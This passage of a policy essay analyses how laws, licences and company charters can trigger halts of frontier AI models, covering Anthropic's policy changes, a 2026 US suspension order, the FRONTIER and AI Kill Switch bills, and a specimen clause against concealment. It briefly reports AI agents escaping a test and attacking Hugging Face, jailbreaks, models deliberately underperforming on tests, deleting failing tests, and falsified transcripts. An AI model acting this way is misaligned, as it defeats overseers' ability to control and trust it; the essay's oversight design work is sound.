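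Critics answered that many people had understood the pledge as binding, and that Anthropic had benefited from that impression with recruits and legislators. Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for creating that impression. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time that he understood the change but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could rise gradually without a fixed line and no one would ever sound the alarm. For someone drafting a trigger, Painter's worry is more serious than the critics' complaint, because an initiator can cite the crossing of a fixed line as grounds for acting.

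In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes that AI can be built safely, but says of the company that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". As a trigger, this statement has an event, the company's own change of mind, but lacks the other six parts.

### Locks on amendment

The February change required little procedure. The chief executive and the officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. The company can publish the new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Several were improvements, including the one that let the Trust request reviews.

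The timing of two other changes shows why a lock is useful. A standard does not constrain a company much if the company can edit it about a week before applying it. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Its reason was that few employees could carry out such a theft, so they hardly affected the risk the standard was meant to address. Eight days later it applied that level for the first time. On 8 July 2026 it revised the definition of its research threshold, and in its next risk report it assessed the models it had on 15 July. The reasons may have been sound both times, and the July change may not have affected the result.

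The mildest way to lock a rule is to require notice before changing it. With 90 days' notice, the February rewrite would have taken effect on 25 May, and the July definition on 6 October. Employees, customers and regulators would have had time to object while the old rule still applied. Notice cannot prevent a repeal, and a cautious company might announce one early just to have the option, but outsiders would at least know that a repeal was possible.

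Requiring outside consent is a stronger safeguard. Anthropic could add it with a small edit to its policy, changing approval "in consultation with" the Trust to approval with the Trust's consent. The Trust might well have agreed to the February change, since the arguments for it were not frivolous. A body further from the company would be harder to persuade, and a developer can give outsiders a say by putting the clause in a contract. If five developers sign the same agreement, none of them can amend it alone. OpenAI's terms with the two attorneys general are the nearest existing example.

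The third lock forbids amendments once a procedure has begun. It should define that start as the first request for a test, rather than the final finding. Otherwise a company that expects a bad result could change the rule before the finding becomes official.

All three can fit into a short clause:

> The company may narrow the trigger event, raise the standard of proof, remove an initiator or weaken a consequence only if the outside trustee consents in writing. The change takes effect 90 days after the company publishes it, and does not apply to any model the company began training before publication or to any procedure already under way.

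Locks also keep mistakes in place. It would have been silly to make Anthropic wait months for permission to space out its rushed three-monthly tests. The sample clause covers only changes that loosen the rule, and lets the company tighten it the same day. Companies tend to describe their changes as clarifications, so the trustee should decide whether a change loosens the rule. A stricter lock also makes a company less willing to sign. Anthropic might never have published a policy in 2023 if it had needed an outsider's permission to change it. For something nobody has tried before, a notice period alone may be the right compromise.

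A company can defeat a clause without rewriting it, by changing the people who carry it out. In 1920, President Wilson could dismiss Secretary of State Lansing even though he could not rewrite the Constitution. From the first request for a test until the decider rules, the company should not be able to dismiss the officer who requested the test, replace the trustees, or end the evaluator's access.

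## Licence revocation and government emergency orders

A company can't repeal a trigger set by statute, as it could one it had set itself. A statute can also let an official halt a model without the developer's consent. This creates a new risk, because the official may act on evidence that neither the developer nor the public can see. The US government stopped two models in this way in June 2026.

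### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have an export licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

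*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the 24 hours before the letter. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way round the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary about it. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also builds competing models, so its interests were mixed. When Rasser wrote in July, it was still unclear whether anyone independent had checked the finding before the government acted on it.

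According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic examined a report that it believed had prompted the order. It said the technique had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other companies' models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic had an incentive to play the finding down, and outsiders had no way to judge. The government did not officially publish the letter, though Bloomberg reported its contents.

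Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that a second letter on 26 June let roughly 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the disputed requests. The filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The filter may be evidence that the government had found a real problem, or only that Anthropic would accept a worse product to end the ban.

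The order's legal basis was doubtful. Export law mainly concerns things that leave the country, but a foreigner who uses Fable 5 never receives the model itself, which stays on Anthropic's servers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. LawAI objected that the government had used powers never designed for frontier AI and had given Anthropic no due process, and it called for legislation.

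The rules for later models were also hard to see. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary security reviews and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the government had still not published the resulting framework by 13 October. Outsiders therefore did not know which models it covered and could not check whether the government was treating Anthropic and its rivals alike.

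An emergency trigger therefore has to bind the official who pulls it. Anthropic could not properly answer an accusation that nobody had put in writing. A drafter can apply to the government the same rule about silence that applies to developers:

> An emergency order lapses 72 hours after service unless the official has given the developer a written statement of the facts relied on and lodged the supporting evidence with the court.

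Under this wording, the June order would have lapsed on Monday evening unless the Commerce Department had set out its case. That is a light burden, since an official who signs such an order should already have the evidence.

### The FRONTIER Act: what the Secretary must find

The most detailed proposal for an emergency power is section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the Act in July as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader one. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, so it covers models that a company never releases.

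The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
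- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The ability to automate AI research is not on the list. To stop a model because it has this ability, the Secretary would have to argue that the ability could lead to one of the listed incidents, most likely a loss of control.

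The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to be present but the disaster need not be close. A developer's lawyer would argue that this reading makes almost every catastrophic risk imminent, so the word adds nothing. The wording suggested after the Davis-Besse case, under which the decision-maker need not tie the danger to a particular date, would prevent that argument.

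The procedure has two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent, in which case the Secretary has to explain why in writing. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis. The deadlines run as follows:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which binds the developer immediately |
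| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to rule, if the developer waited until day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order ends, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 ends, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

A developer shortens the first stage by requesting a hearing immediately, because the provisional order ends seven days after the ruling. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but federal purchasing rules use it to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief. That standard suits a short emergency order because an official can meet it without the developer's complete files.

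Every order must state what would end it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer that applies for release. An order also covers the developer's affiliates and successors, so a company could not escape it by moving the project to a sister firm. Modified versions of the model are covered too, as are later models trained largely on its outputs, which could otherwise copy its abilities. Breaking an order costs up to $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who does so wilfully risks ten years in prison.

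### The verifiers, and a developer that keeps quiet

Most of the Secretary's evidence would come from independent verification organisations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license. Each very large developer must hire one, give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and receive a report from it at least every six months. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over disasters, which gives them one less reason to be timid. But the developer chooses and pays its verifier, and the Secretary only has to consider the referral.

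"Very large" means more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A company that kept its best models in-house and sold little would need no verifier, however much it spent. If its revenue were $50 million or less, it would also be exempt from the annual audits and the regular reports on internal use. The Secretary could still issue an order against it but would have very little to base one on.

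The bill handles incidents better. A developer must report a loss of control within 72 hours of learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so it cannot postpone the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. Under that wording, OpenAI would arguably have had to report its agents in late May instead of July.

Section 8 has no rule for a developer that withholds evidence. It does not let the Secretary demand documents, test a model, or presume anything from a refusal. Suppose that on day 2 a verifier asks for a model's test logs, and the developer's lawyers argue about the request for six weeks. On day 45, the Secretary must have a written finding or let the order lapse. The bill then forbids a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different, so a developer could defeat the order by withholding the logs until it lapses.

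A confident Secretary could treat the refusal as evidence, and a court might accept that. The refusal might even count as a new fact. But the regulators at Davis-Besse also had the legal power to act without proof, and they backed down. Meanwhile, the developer would owe up to $1 million a day for denying access, or $45 million over the whole period for one violation. It might be willing to pay that to finish an important model.

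Two additions would close the gap:

> If the developer does not produce a record within five days of the Secretary's written request, the 45-day period stops until it does. The Secretary may presume that the missing record would support the order.

A Secretary could abuse this by asking for records that do not exist. The developer should therefore be able to ask a judge to strike out an unreasonable request, and the judge should have to rule within a week.

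Employees could provide evidence that the developer withholds. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the bill for creating a confidential channel for incident reports without protecting the jobs of staff who use it. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, so they could not fill the gaps left by a weak federal system. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

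### The kill switch bill and the American AI Security Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do so after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred.

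An incident is covered if an AI system interferes with an instruction to shut it down, does unintended harm that kills at least ten people or costs $100 million, hides something from the mechanisms that monitor it, or gets out of control. The last category is extremely broad, since it includes any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. That could describe a programming assistant that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished. Concealment is a trigger event in its own right, but only if the AI system does it, so an executive who hid a test result would not set it off.

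The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but OpenAI could argue that the test was still "structured". The bill also covers only companies that offer a system to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it might not cover an unreleased model like the one behind most of the attack. A drafter could fix both problems by covering internal models and ending the exemption as soon as a system reaches anything outside the test.

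The bill has stronger provisions on evidence than section 8. The Secretary could demand documents and testimony, and a company under an order would have to preserve the model and its records. Officials would then audit or inspect the company to check that it had obeyed. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million.

The bill's procedural safeguards are much weaker. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the bill treats the request as refused. The company can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the order has no expiry date and need not state what would end it, so an official could keep it in force by doing nothing. A better law would combine this bill's power to demand evidence with the FRONTIER Act's time limits.

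Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. As Mills describes it, developers of the most powerful models would have to give the National Security Agency full access before release. The agency would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Unlike the other two bills, this one would have the government examine a model before anyone had to suspect a problem. But if the duty is tied to release, a developer can postpone the review indefinitely by keeping the model in-house, where it may already be doing AI research.

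None of the three bills had become law by December 2026. Any that the current Congress has not passed before it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Taking away a licence

An emergency order interrupts something a developer was free to do. Under licensing, the developer needs permission from the start, so the regulator can make supplying evidence a condition of that permission.

Section 558(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code sets the general American rule. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must tell the holder in writing what conduct may justify this and give it an "opportunity to demonstrate or achieve compliance". Exceptions apply to wilful conduct and to cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action. The rule did not help Anthropic in June, because the company had no licence to lose and the export control statute exempts the Commerce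 Department's decisions from section 558.

A developer that hides records on purpose should fall within the exception for wilful conduct, but the regulator would have to prove the purpose, and courts have disagreed about whether carelessness can count. It is simpler for the regulator to give notice and a chance to comply, as the rule requires. It can do both with a written request that names the missing record, warns of suspension and sets a deadline for reply. A developer that reads the request and still sends nothing will find it hard to claim an oversight.

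Under the same section, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency is considering a "timely and sufficient" application to renew it. A developer could file a thin application on the last day and keep training for months. The licensing rules should provide that an application without the required test results is not sufficient. The old licence would then expire on its printed date without the regulator having to prove anything.

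Concealment alone can also justify revoking a licence. In *FCC v WOKO* (1946), a radio station in Albany had hidden for about twelve years that a network executive and his family owned 24% of its shares. The regulator refused to renew the station's licence, though it had not found that the truth would have changed any of its decisions. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal, writing that "the fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed" because a regulator has to rely on what licence holders tell it. The decision was hard on the owners of more than half the shares, who had apparently known nothing about the deception.

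Similarly, an American pilot who refuses a police alcohol test can lose the right to fly, and the aviation regulator does not have to show that the pilot had been drinking.

For an AI licence, the wording could be:

> The regulator shall suspend the licence if the developer has not produced a listed record within 14 days of a written request. It shall revoke the licence if the developer knowingly withheld, altered or destroyed such a record. The regulator need not show in either case that the record would have revealed a danger.

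This separates a disorganised developer, which can recover its licence by sending the file, from a dishonest one. The licence should also specify what a developer may not do after losing it. Otherwise, a developer might stop selling a model but keep using it for research.

The FRONTIER Act contains a rule of this kind, but applies it to verifiers when it should apply to developers. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier's plan for doing its work proved "materially misleading or inaccurate". Developers need no licence. A large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop a frontier model, but the statement mostly covers names, addresses and owners. The penalty for filing a false statement, or none at all, is $10,000 a day, which would hardly affect a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

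### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act does not license developers of general-purpose models, but it sets heavy fines for failing to provide evidence. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer. If these are insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

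The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A developer that refuses access, ignores a request or sends incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit is €1.2 billion, so refusing can cost far more than under the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty unless the refusal lasts for years. Negligence is enough, so a developer that carelessly lost its records could still be fined.

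One part of Article 93 gives a developer a reason to resist testing. The Commission can require measures against a risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and a developer that withholds access may prevent that evaluation. The power to restrict or recall a model has no such condition, so the Commission could use that instead, but it would still have to justify the step as necessary and appropriate.

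The procedure is slow for an emergency. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue", and the AI Act sets no deadline comparable to the 45 or 90 days in the American bill. The Act also leaves the gap for in-house models open, because its rules apply mainly once a developer puts a model on the European market.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 |
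|---|---|---|---|
| What the official must establish | An imminent catastrophic risk | That a listed incident has occurred | That the measure is necessary and appropriate; risk-reduction measures also need an evaluation |
| How long the measure lasts | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No limit | No fixed limit |
| Reach over unreleased models | Yes | Doubtful | Mostly no |
| If the developer withholds evidence | No rule in section 8; fines for denying a verifier access | Subpoena and fines | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |

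None of the three treats a refusal as equivalent to a finding of danger, so a drafter who wants that result has to add a deeming clause.

### Political misuse

An official who can halt a model can also use that power to punish a company. In March 2026, after Anthropic sought limits on how its models would be used, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, and a senior Pentagon official publicly called its chief executive "a liar". People could reasonably wonder whether the June order was retaliation, though Rasser does not claim that it was. He argues that the government needed a proper process even if its technical case was sound, and he wants Congress to create a security review agency for all frontier developers. He answers fears that companies or politicians would capture such an agency by noting that one company's unchecked claims had already led to the shutdown of another's product.

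The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but only in a single line of its definitions, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The Secretary of Commerce must consult this official before making a finding but can ignore the advice. The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment, but only after publishing methods for one, and can therefore avoid the assessment by never publishing them. An order lasting more than a week should need the agreement of a technical body whose members the Secretary cannot dismiss.

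Short orders limit the damage from misuse only if someone can challenge them in time. Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A shutdown like the one in June could therefore begin and end without a judge seeing the evidence. The bill would require publication of final orders but not provisional ones, although committees of Congress would receive a copy within three days.

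A court could decide within seven days whether the file contains evidence that might lead a reasonable official to suspect the danger. If the order stayed in force until then, the developer would get an early hearing without any loss of protection for the public.

The FRONTIER Act tries to stop officials from avoiding its procedure. Section 8 would be the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could cite a different reason, such as an ordinary security flaw, and go back to export controls. The rule should cover any federal order that has the effect of halting a frontier model on safety or security grounds.

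### Secret evidence

Both sides will have material they can't publish. The developer has trade secrets, and a government that describes a jailbreak in detail tells attackers how to use it. Sealing the evidence solves most of this problem. The judge and security-cleared lawyers for the developer would see everything, and the public would get the reasons for the decision with the sensitive parts removed.

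American courts have required some disclosure in security cases. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. Two years later, a federal appeals court held that Ralls should have had access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before losing its property, though the government could keep the classified evidence secret. An AI emergency may be too urgent for a hearing beforehand, but the government can give the developer the unclassified evidence with the order or soon after.

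Published reasons must also be specific enough to be useful. Other developers would learn nothing from "national security concerns." If the published reason were instead "Users can bypass the safeguard against writing attack software, and the developer has not yet blocked the method," they would know what to check in their own models without learning how the bypass works.

### Users who depend on the model

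The June order harmed people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic spoke of recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its older models stayed available, which limited the harm, but a business that had built its software around Fable 5 had no warning. A hospital or power company in that position might face danger.

Narrower orders can help. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict particular users, purposes or means of access, and under the kill switch bill, essential services could move to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The June order was also narrow as written, applying only to foreigners, but it became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from others. Before signing an order, an official should have to ask the developer whether it can carry out the restriction as written, even if the developer has only an hour to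 answer. Developers should also keep an older model ready and practise switching to it.

This objection is much weaker when the trigger concerns a model that a company uses only for its own research, which is the case that prompts most of the concern about concealment. Such a model has no outside customers, so an order to stop using it would not cut off any hospitals.

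## A specimen clause tested against five kinds of concealment

The specimen clause below is a licence condition. It is an illustration, and no legislature or company has adopted it.

> **1. Reports.** On the first day of each month, the Developer shall send the Regulator the complete results of the Listed Tests for every version of each Covered Model, the raw logs, and a list of every time a model went outside its test environment. A named executive shall certify the report.
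>
> **2. Trigger.** This clause applies if (a) there are reasonable grounds to suspect that a Covered Model can complete more than half of the Listed Research Tasks without human help, or (b) any part of a report is missing. A record is missing if the Developer cannot vouch for it or will not let the Evaluator check it.
>
> **3. Notice.** The Regulator, the Evaluator or any ten employees who have read the report may give notice. The Regulator shall give it within 3 days of a missed report. Once notice is given, the Developer shall not delete records, release the model or copy it to another site.
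>
> **4. Cure.** The Developer has 7 days from the notice to supply what is missing and answer any suspicion. The procedure ends if the Evaluator confirms that neither ground remains.
>
> **5. Interim limits.** After those 7 days, the Developer shall not use the model for AI research. If a record is still missing 14 days later, the Developer shall also stop training the model.
>
> **6. Ruling.** The Panel shall rule within 21 days of the start of the interim limits, and shall order a stop if either ground remains. It need not find that the model has the capability. If the Panel does not rule in time, the limits end, unless a record is still missing.
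>
> **7. Release.** A stop bars the Developer from training the model or using it for AI research. It ends when the Evaluator confirms that neither ground remains, when the Panel accepts the Developer's safety case, or after 90 days unless the Panel renews it. The 90 days do not run while a record is missing.
>
> **8. Cost.** If a stop under ground (a) proves mistaken, the Fund shall pay for the chips it left idle, less any income from them during the stop. The Fund pays nothing to a Developer that missed the 7-day deadline for any record.

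A schedule would define the capitalised terms. "Covered Model" should include models the developer has never released and later models trained on their outputs. The Listed Research Tasks might be thirty jobs that each take a skilled researcher several days. The Evaluator is an outside assessor the developer cannot dismiss. The Panel is three people a court appoints in advance, none with a financial interest in any AI developer. All licensed developers pay into the Fund.

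The initiators do not include the safety officer, whom the chief executive can dismiss, although the officer could be one of the ten employees.

### A missed report, day by day

Suppose the monthly report does not arrive and the developer never sends it.

| Day | What happens | What the developer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The report is due and does not arrive | Everything |
| 3 | The Regulator gives notice | Train the model and use it for research, but not release it, copy it elsewhere or delete records |
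| 10 | The cure period ends and the interim limits begin | Train the model, do research with other models, serve customers |
| 24 | The report is still missing, so training stops | Train other models and do research with them, serve customers |
| 31 | Last day for the Panel to rule; it orders a stop | The same as on day 24 |
| 121 | The stop would expire, but the missing report has kept the 90 days from running | The same, until the report arrives and the Evaluator has checked it |

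A developer that merely forgot the date can send the report on day 4 and lose almost nothing. Customers keep any model they already use, so they don't suddenly lose it. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, criticises the US order of June 2026 for that kind of sudden loss.

The timetable gives a developer acting in bad faith a lot of time. Its last honest report could be a month old on day 0, and training continues until day 24, so the Regulator could be nearly eight weeks behind. A training run with three weeks left would finish before the halt, though the developer could not lawfully use the result for AI research. Halting training on day 10 would close most of that gap, but it would also make the consequences of every late report far more severe.

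Mistakes will happen under ground (a), where the Panel acts on suspicion. Suppose it orders a stop on day 31 and the Evaluator clears the model on day 51. If the idle chips cost $2 million a day, the 20-day stop costs $40 million. If the developer recovers 60% of that by renting them out, the Fund pays the remaining $16 million. Eight developers contributing $10 million a year each could cover five such mistakes a year. The Fund doesn't pay for a lost lead over rivals, which may be worth more than the chips but nobody can measure fairly.

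The Panel could also release a model in stages. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses a cap on training compute that rises once a stated condition is met. A developer with a promising but incomplete safety case might resume training up to a tenth of the planned compute, then face another test.

### Access refused

In Wilson's case, the cabinet could not act without Dr Grayson's account of the patient. Under the specimen clause, the developer can turn the Evaluator away, but a record it "will not let the Evaluator check" counts as missing. A stop then follows by day 31, without anyone having to rule on what the model can do.

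A developer that denies everyone access could secretly break the ban on research use. The Regulator would then depend on cloud records, an employee willing to talk, or the threat of revoking the licence. A clause cannot replace that outside evidence, however it is worded.

Ransomware could lock an honest developer out of its own logs on the day the report is due, and seven days might not be enough to restore them. The schedule should list acceptable explanations, as the FDA does for factories, and let the Evaluator extend the cure period once. The ban on research use would still start on day 10, because the Regulator knows no more about the model than it would after a refusal.

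### True but partial reports

Suppose the developer accurately reports that its model completed 11 of the 30 research tasks, but leaves out a version with better tools that completed 20. Pompidou's bulletins misled the public in the same way. The specimen clause covers "every version", so the omission counts as a missing record. Any ten employees who know about the other version and have read the report can give notice.

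The clause does not catch a developer that never builds the version with better tools, because there is then no result to leave out and the executive can honestly certify the report. Only the Evaluator's own test would find the capability, so the licence should let the Evaluator use any tools the developer's researchers use.

"Complete" is also a strict standard. A report might contain thousands of files, and a hostile official could give notice over one missing spreadsheet. Limiting the duty to "material" records would lead to arguments about which records are material, and the developer would usually win because it has read them. The cure period protects the developer better, since it can send the spreadsheet and end the matter. It also helps that rivals cannot give notice.

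### A decider who gains from concealment

Brezhnev's colleagues kept him in office by doing nothing, but Panel members cannot help the developer that way. If a record is missing and the Panel does nothing, the interim limits stay in force. The ban on financial interests also removes the members' most obvious motive for helping the developer.

Three members are also harder to capture than one. If each has a 20% chance of secretly favouring the developer, the chance that at least two do is about 10%. This calculation assumes that the members' biases are independent, so it fails if the same minister influences all three appointments and regards the developer as a national champion. A member may also hope for a future job at the company.

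The larger gap is deliberate, and it lets the limits end on day 31 if the developer has supplied every record and the Panel still hasn't ruled on a suspicion. The Evaluator can give a new notice, but the developer then gets another seven days. Without this expiry, a lazy or hostile Panel could restrict an innocent developer indefinitely.

People with no stake in AI may know little about it and could order a stop because they misread an ordinary result. The developer's best remedy is clause 7, which lets the Evaluator test the model and end the stop without the Panel's agreement.

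### Falsified records

Suppose a model completed 21 of the 30 tasks, and someone changed six results so that the report shows 15, which is not "more than half". If the Evaluator picks five tasks at random and reruns them, the chance of including at least one altered result is about 70%. With ten tasks it is about 93%. If the developer can't explain a mismatch, it can't vouch for the record, so the Panel does not have to establish who changed the record or why.

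Re-running tasks and filing daily hashes of the logs will not catch a model that deliberately does badly on every test. The Evaluator would need to compare the model's test results with its ordinary work, where it has less reason to underperform.

Mismatches can also occur without concealment, since the same model may fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next. The Evaluator should repeat a task several times before treating the report as false.

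The words "cannot vouch for" could also make almost every report incomplete if read literally, because agents' transcripts can contain many small falsehoods, as METR found at OpenAI. That reading would punish the developers that check their logs most carefully. A developer should count as having cured the defect if it finds an alteration itself, reports it within a week and supplies a second record of the same events.

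### A developer that does not know

Clause 1 names the tests and the date, so "We have not tested that" is no defence. The list of times a model left its test environment also helps, because engineers must report each one even if they do not understand what it means.

The clause will still miss any danger that none of the Listed Tests measures, so someone other than the developers needs to revise the schedule regularly.

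The clause is most likely to harm honest developers in this case, because the tests may be inconclusive for everyone. Suppose ten of 100 models are dangerous, and the tests leave those ten and 20 harmless ones under suspicion. The Panel stops all 30, and two-thirds of the stops are mistakes. This does less harm than letting all 30 run only if missing a dangerous model is more than twice as harmful as stopping a harmless one. The parties should accept that ratio before they sign, because "reasonable grounds to suspect" commits them to it.

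### Moving the clause out of a licence

| | Licence | Agreement between rival developers | Company charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it | The Regulator and the courts | The other developers, through arbitration | Shareholders, or a trustee if the charter gives one the right to sue |
| Who gives notice of a missed report | The Regulator | An inspectorate that the parties fund jointly | The Evaluator |
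| What a refusal costs | Permission to work | A deposit | Mostly reputation |
| The easiest way out | Moving the project abroad | Withdrawing | Amending the charter |

A mere promise between rivals would probably not hold. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three equal companies and asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before they will accept it. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough. A company choosing alone requires about 8.3%:

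- 0.25% because it would rather have its profits sooner
- 0.5% because it ignores the two-thirds of the hazard that falls on the others
- 7.5% because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the market

Each company would therefore gain by speeding up again after promising to slow down. The exact figures depend on the model's settings, which assume that racing companies spend half their compute on research. But the reward for arriving first is large enough that the agreement needs a stronger penalty than brief bad publicity.

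A deposit held by a custodian could supply one. Suppose cheating for a month is worth $200 million and the Evaluator would catch half of all cheats. The deposit must then exceed $400 million, because a cheat expects to lose only half of it. With better inspection the deposit could be smaller. If the Evaluator caught 80% of cheats, it would have to exceed only $250 million.

American competition law is a serious obstacle to such a contract. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists a pause at an agreed safety threshold as one way companies could cooperate, but warns that courts may treat it as a restriction on output. A pause required by statute would avoid this problem. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers have already sued over an alleged deal to slow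 down, which they trace largely to public statements made on a single day. A signed contract with a timetable would be much easier for plaintiffs to challenge.

Governments can sign such an agreement without that worry, but no court above them can reliably enforce it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some of its terms are stricter than the specimen clause. A country accused of a breach has five days to explain itself, and if the treaty's technical body can't confirm what AI chips are doing, their owner must switch them off.

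The draft also gives the United States and China, the initial members of its Executive Council, a veto over the council's decisions. A challenge inspection needs both to agree, so either could block inspections of its own data centres, which are the ones that matter most. The draft works better where an activity is forbidden unless both sides approve it. Medium-sized training runs need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, so either side can prevent one by not signing.

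A treaty may also need a faster timetable as it ages. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving less time to respond. In one illustrative example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved. A 31-day procedure that is quick enough in the first year could be too slow in the third, so the parties should review the timetable every year.

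Inside a company, the clause's main weakness is enforcement. Shareholders can ask a court to uphold a charter, but a stop would probably lower the value of their shares, so they can't be relied on to enforce this clause. The charter should give an outside trustee the right to sue and to veto any amendment that weakens the clause. Repeating the clause in the company's published safety framework would also allow weak public enforcement under California's law.

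A company drafting that framework can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which anyone may copy, but it will need precise wording for the stop itself. Stelling and colleagues gave one company only 25% on this point because it promised to "pause development when necessary" without saying what would make a pause necessary. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or family, romantic or household ties to its staff. The charter could apply the same rule to the Panel.

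### Ten questions for any clause

The answers in the table concern section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the emergency power in a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Question | Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Could an outsider tell that the event has happened? | No. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is a forecast, and a missing report is not a trigger | Poor |
| 2. Who can start the procedure without the developer's consent? | Only the Secretary of Commerce. A verifier must refer an imminent risk, but the Secretary need not act on it | Mixed |
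| 3. Can the decider get the raw evidence? | Officials can order an extra assessment and read the files behind it, but only for very large developers | Mixed |
| 4. Is the decider independent of both the accuser and the accused? | The Secretary issues the order, may choose the hearing officer and makes the ruling | Poor |
| 5. Could the decider meet the standard of proof with a third of the file? | Probably, since "adequate evidence" is a modest standard | Good |
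| 6. What happens the day after a record goes missing? | Nothing under section 8, though other sections provide for fines | Poor |
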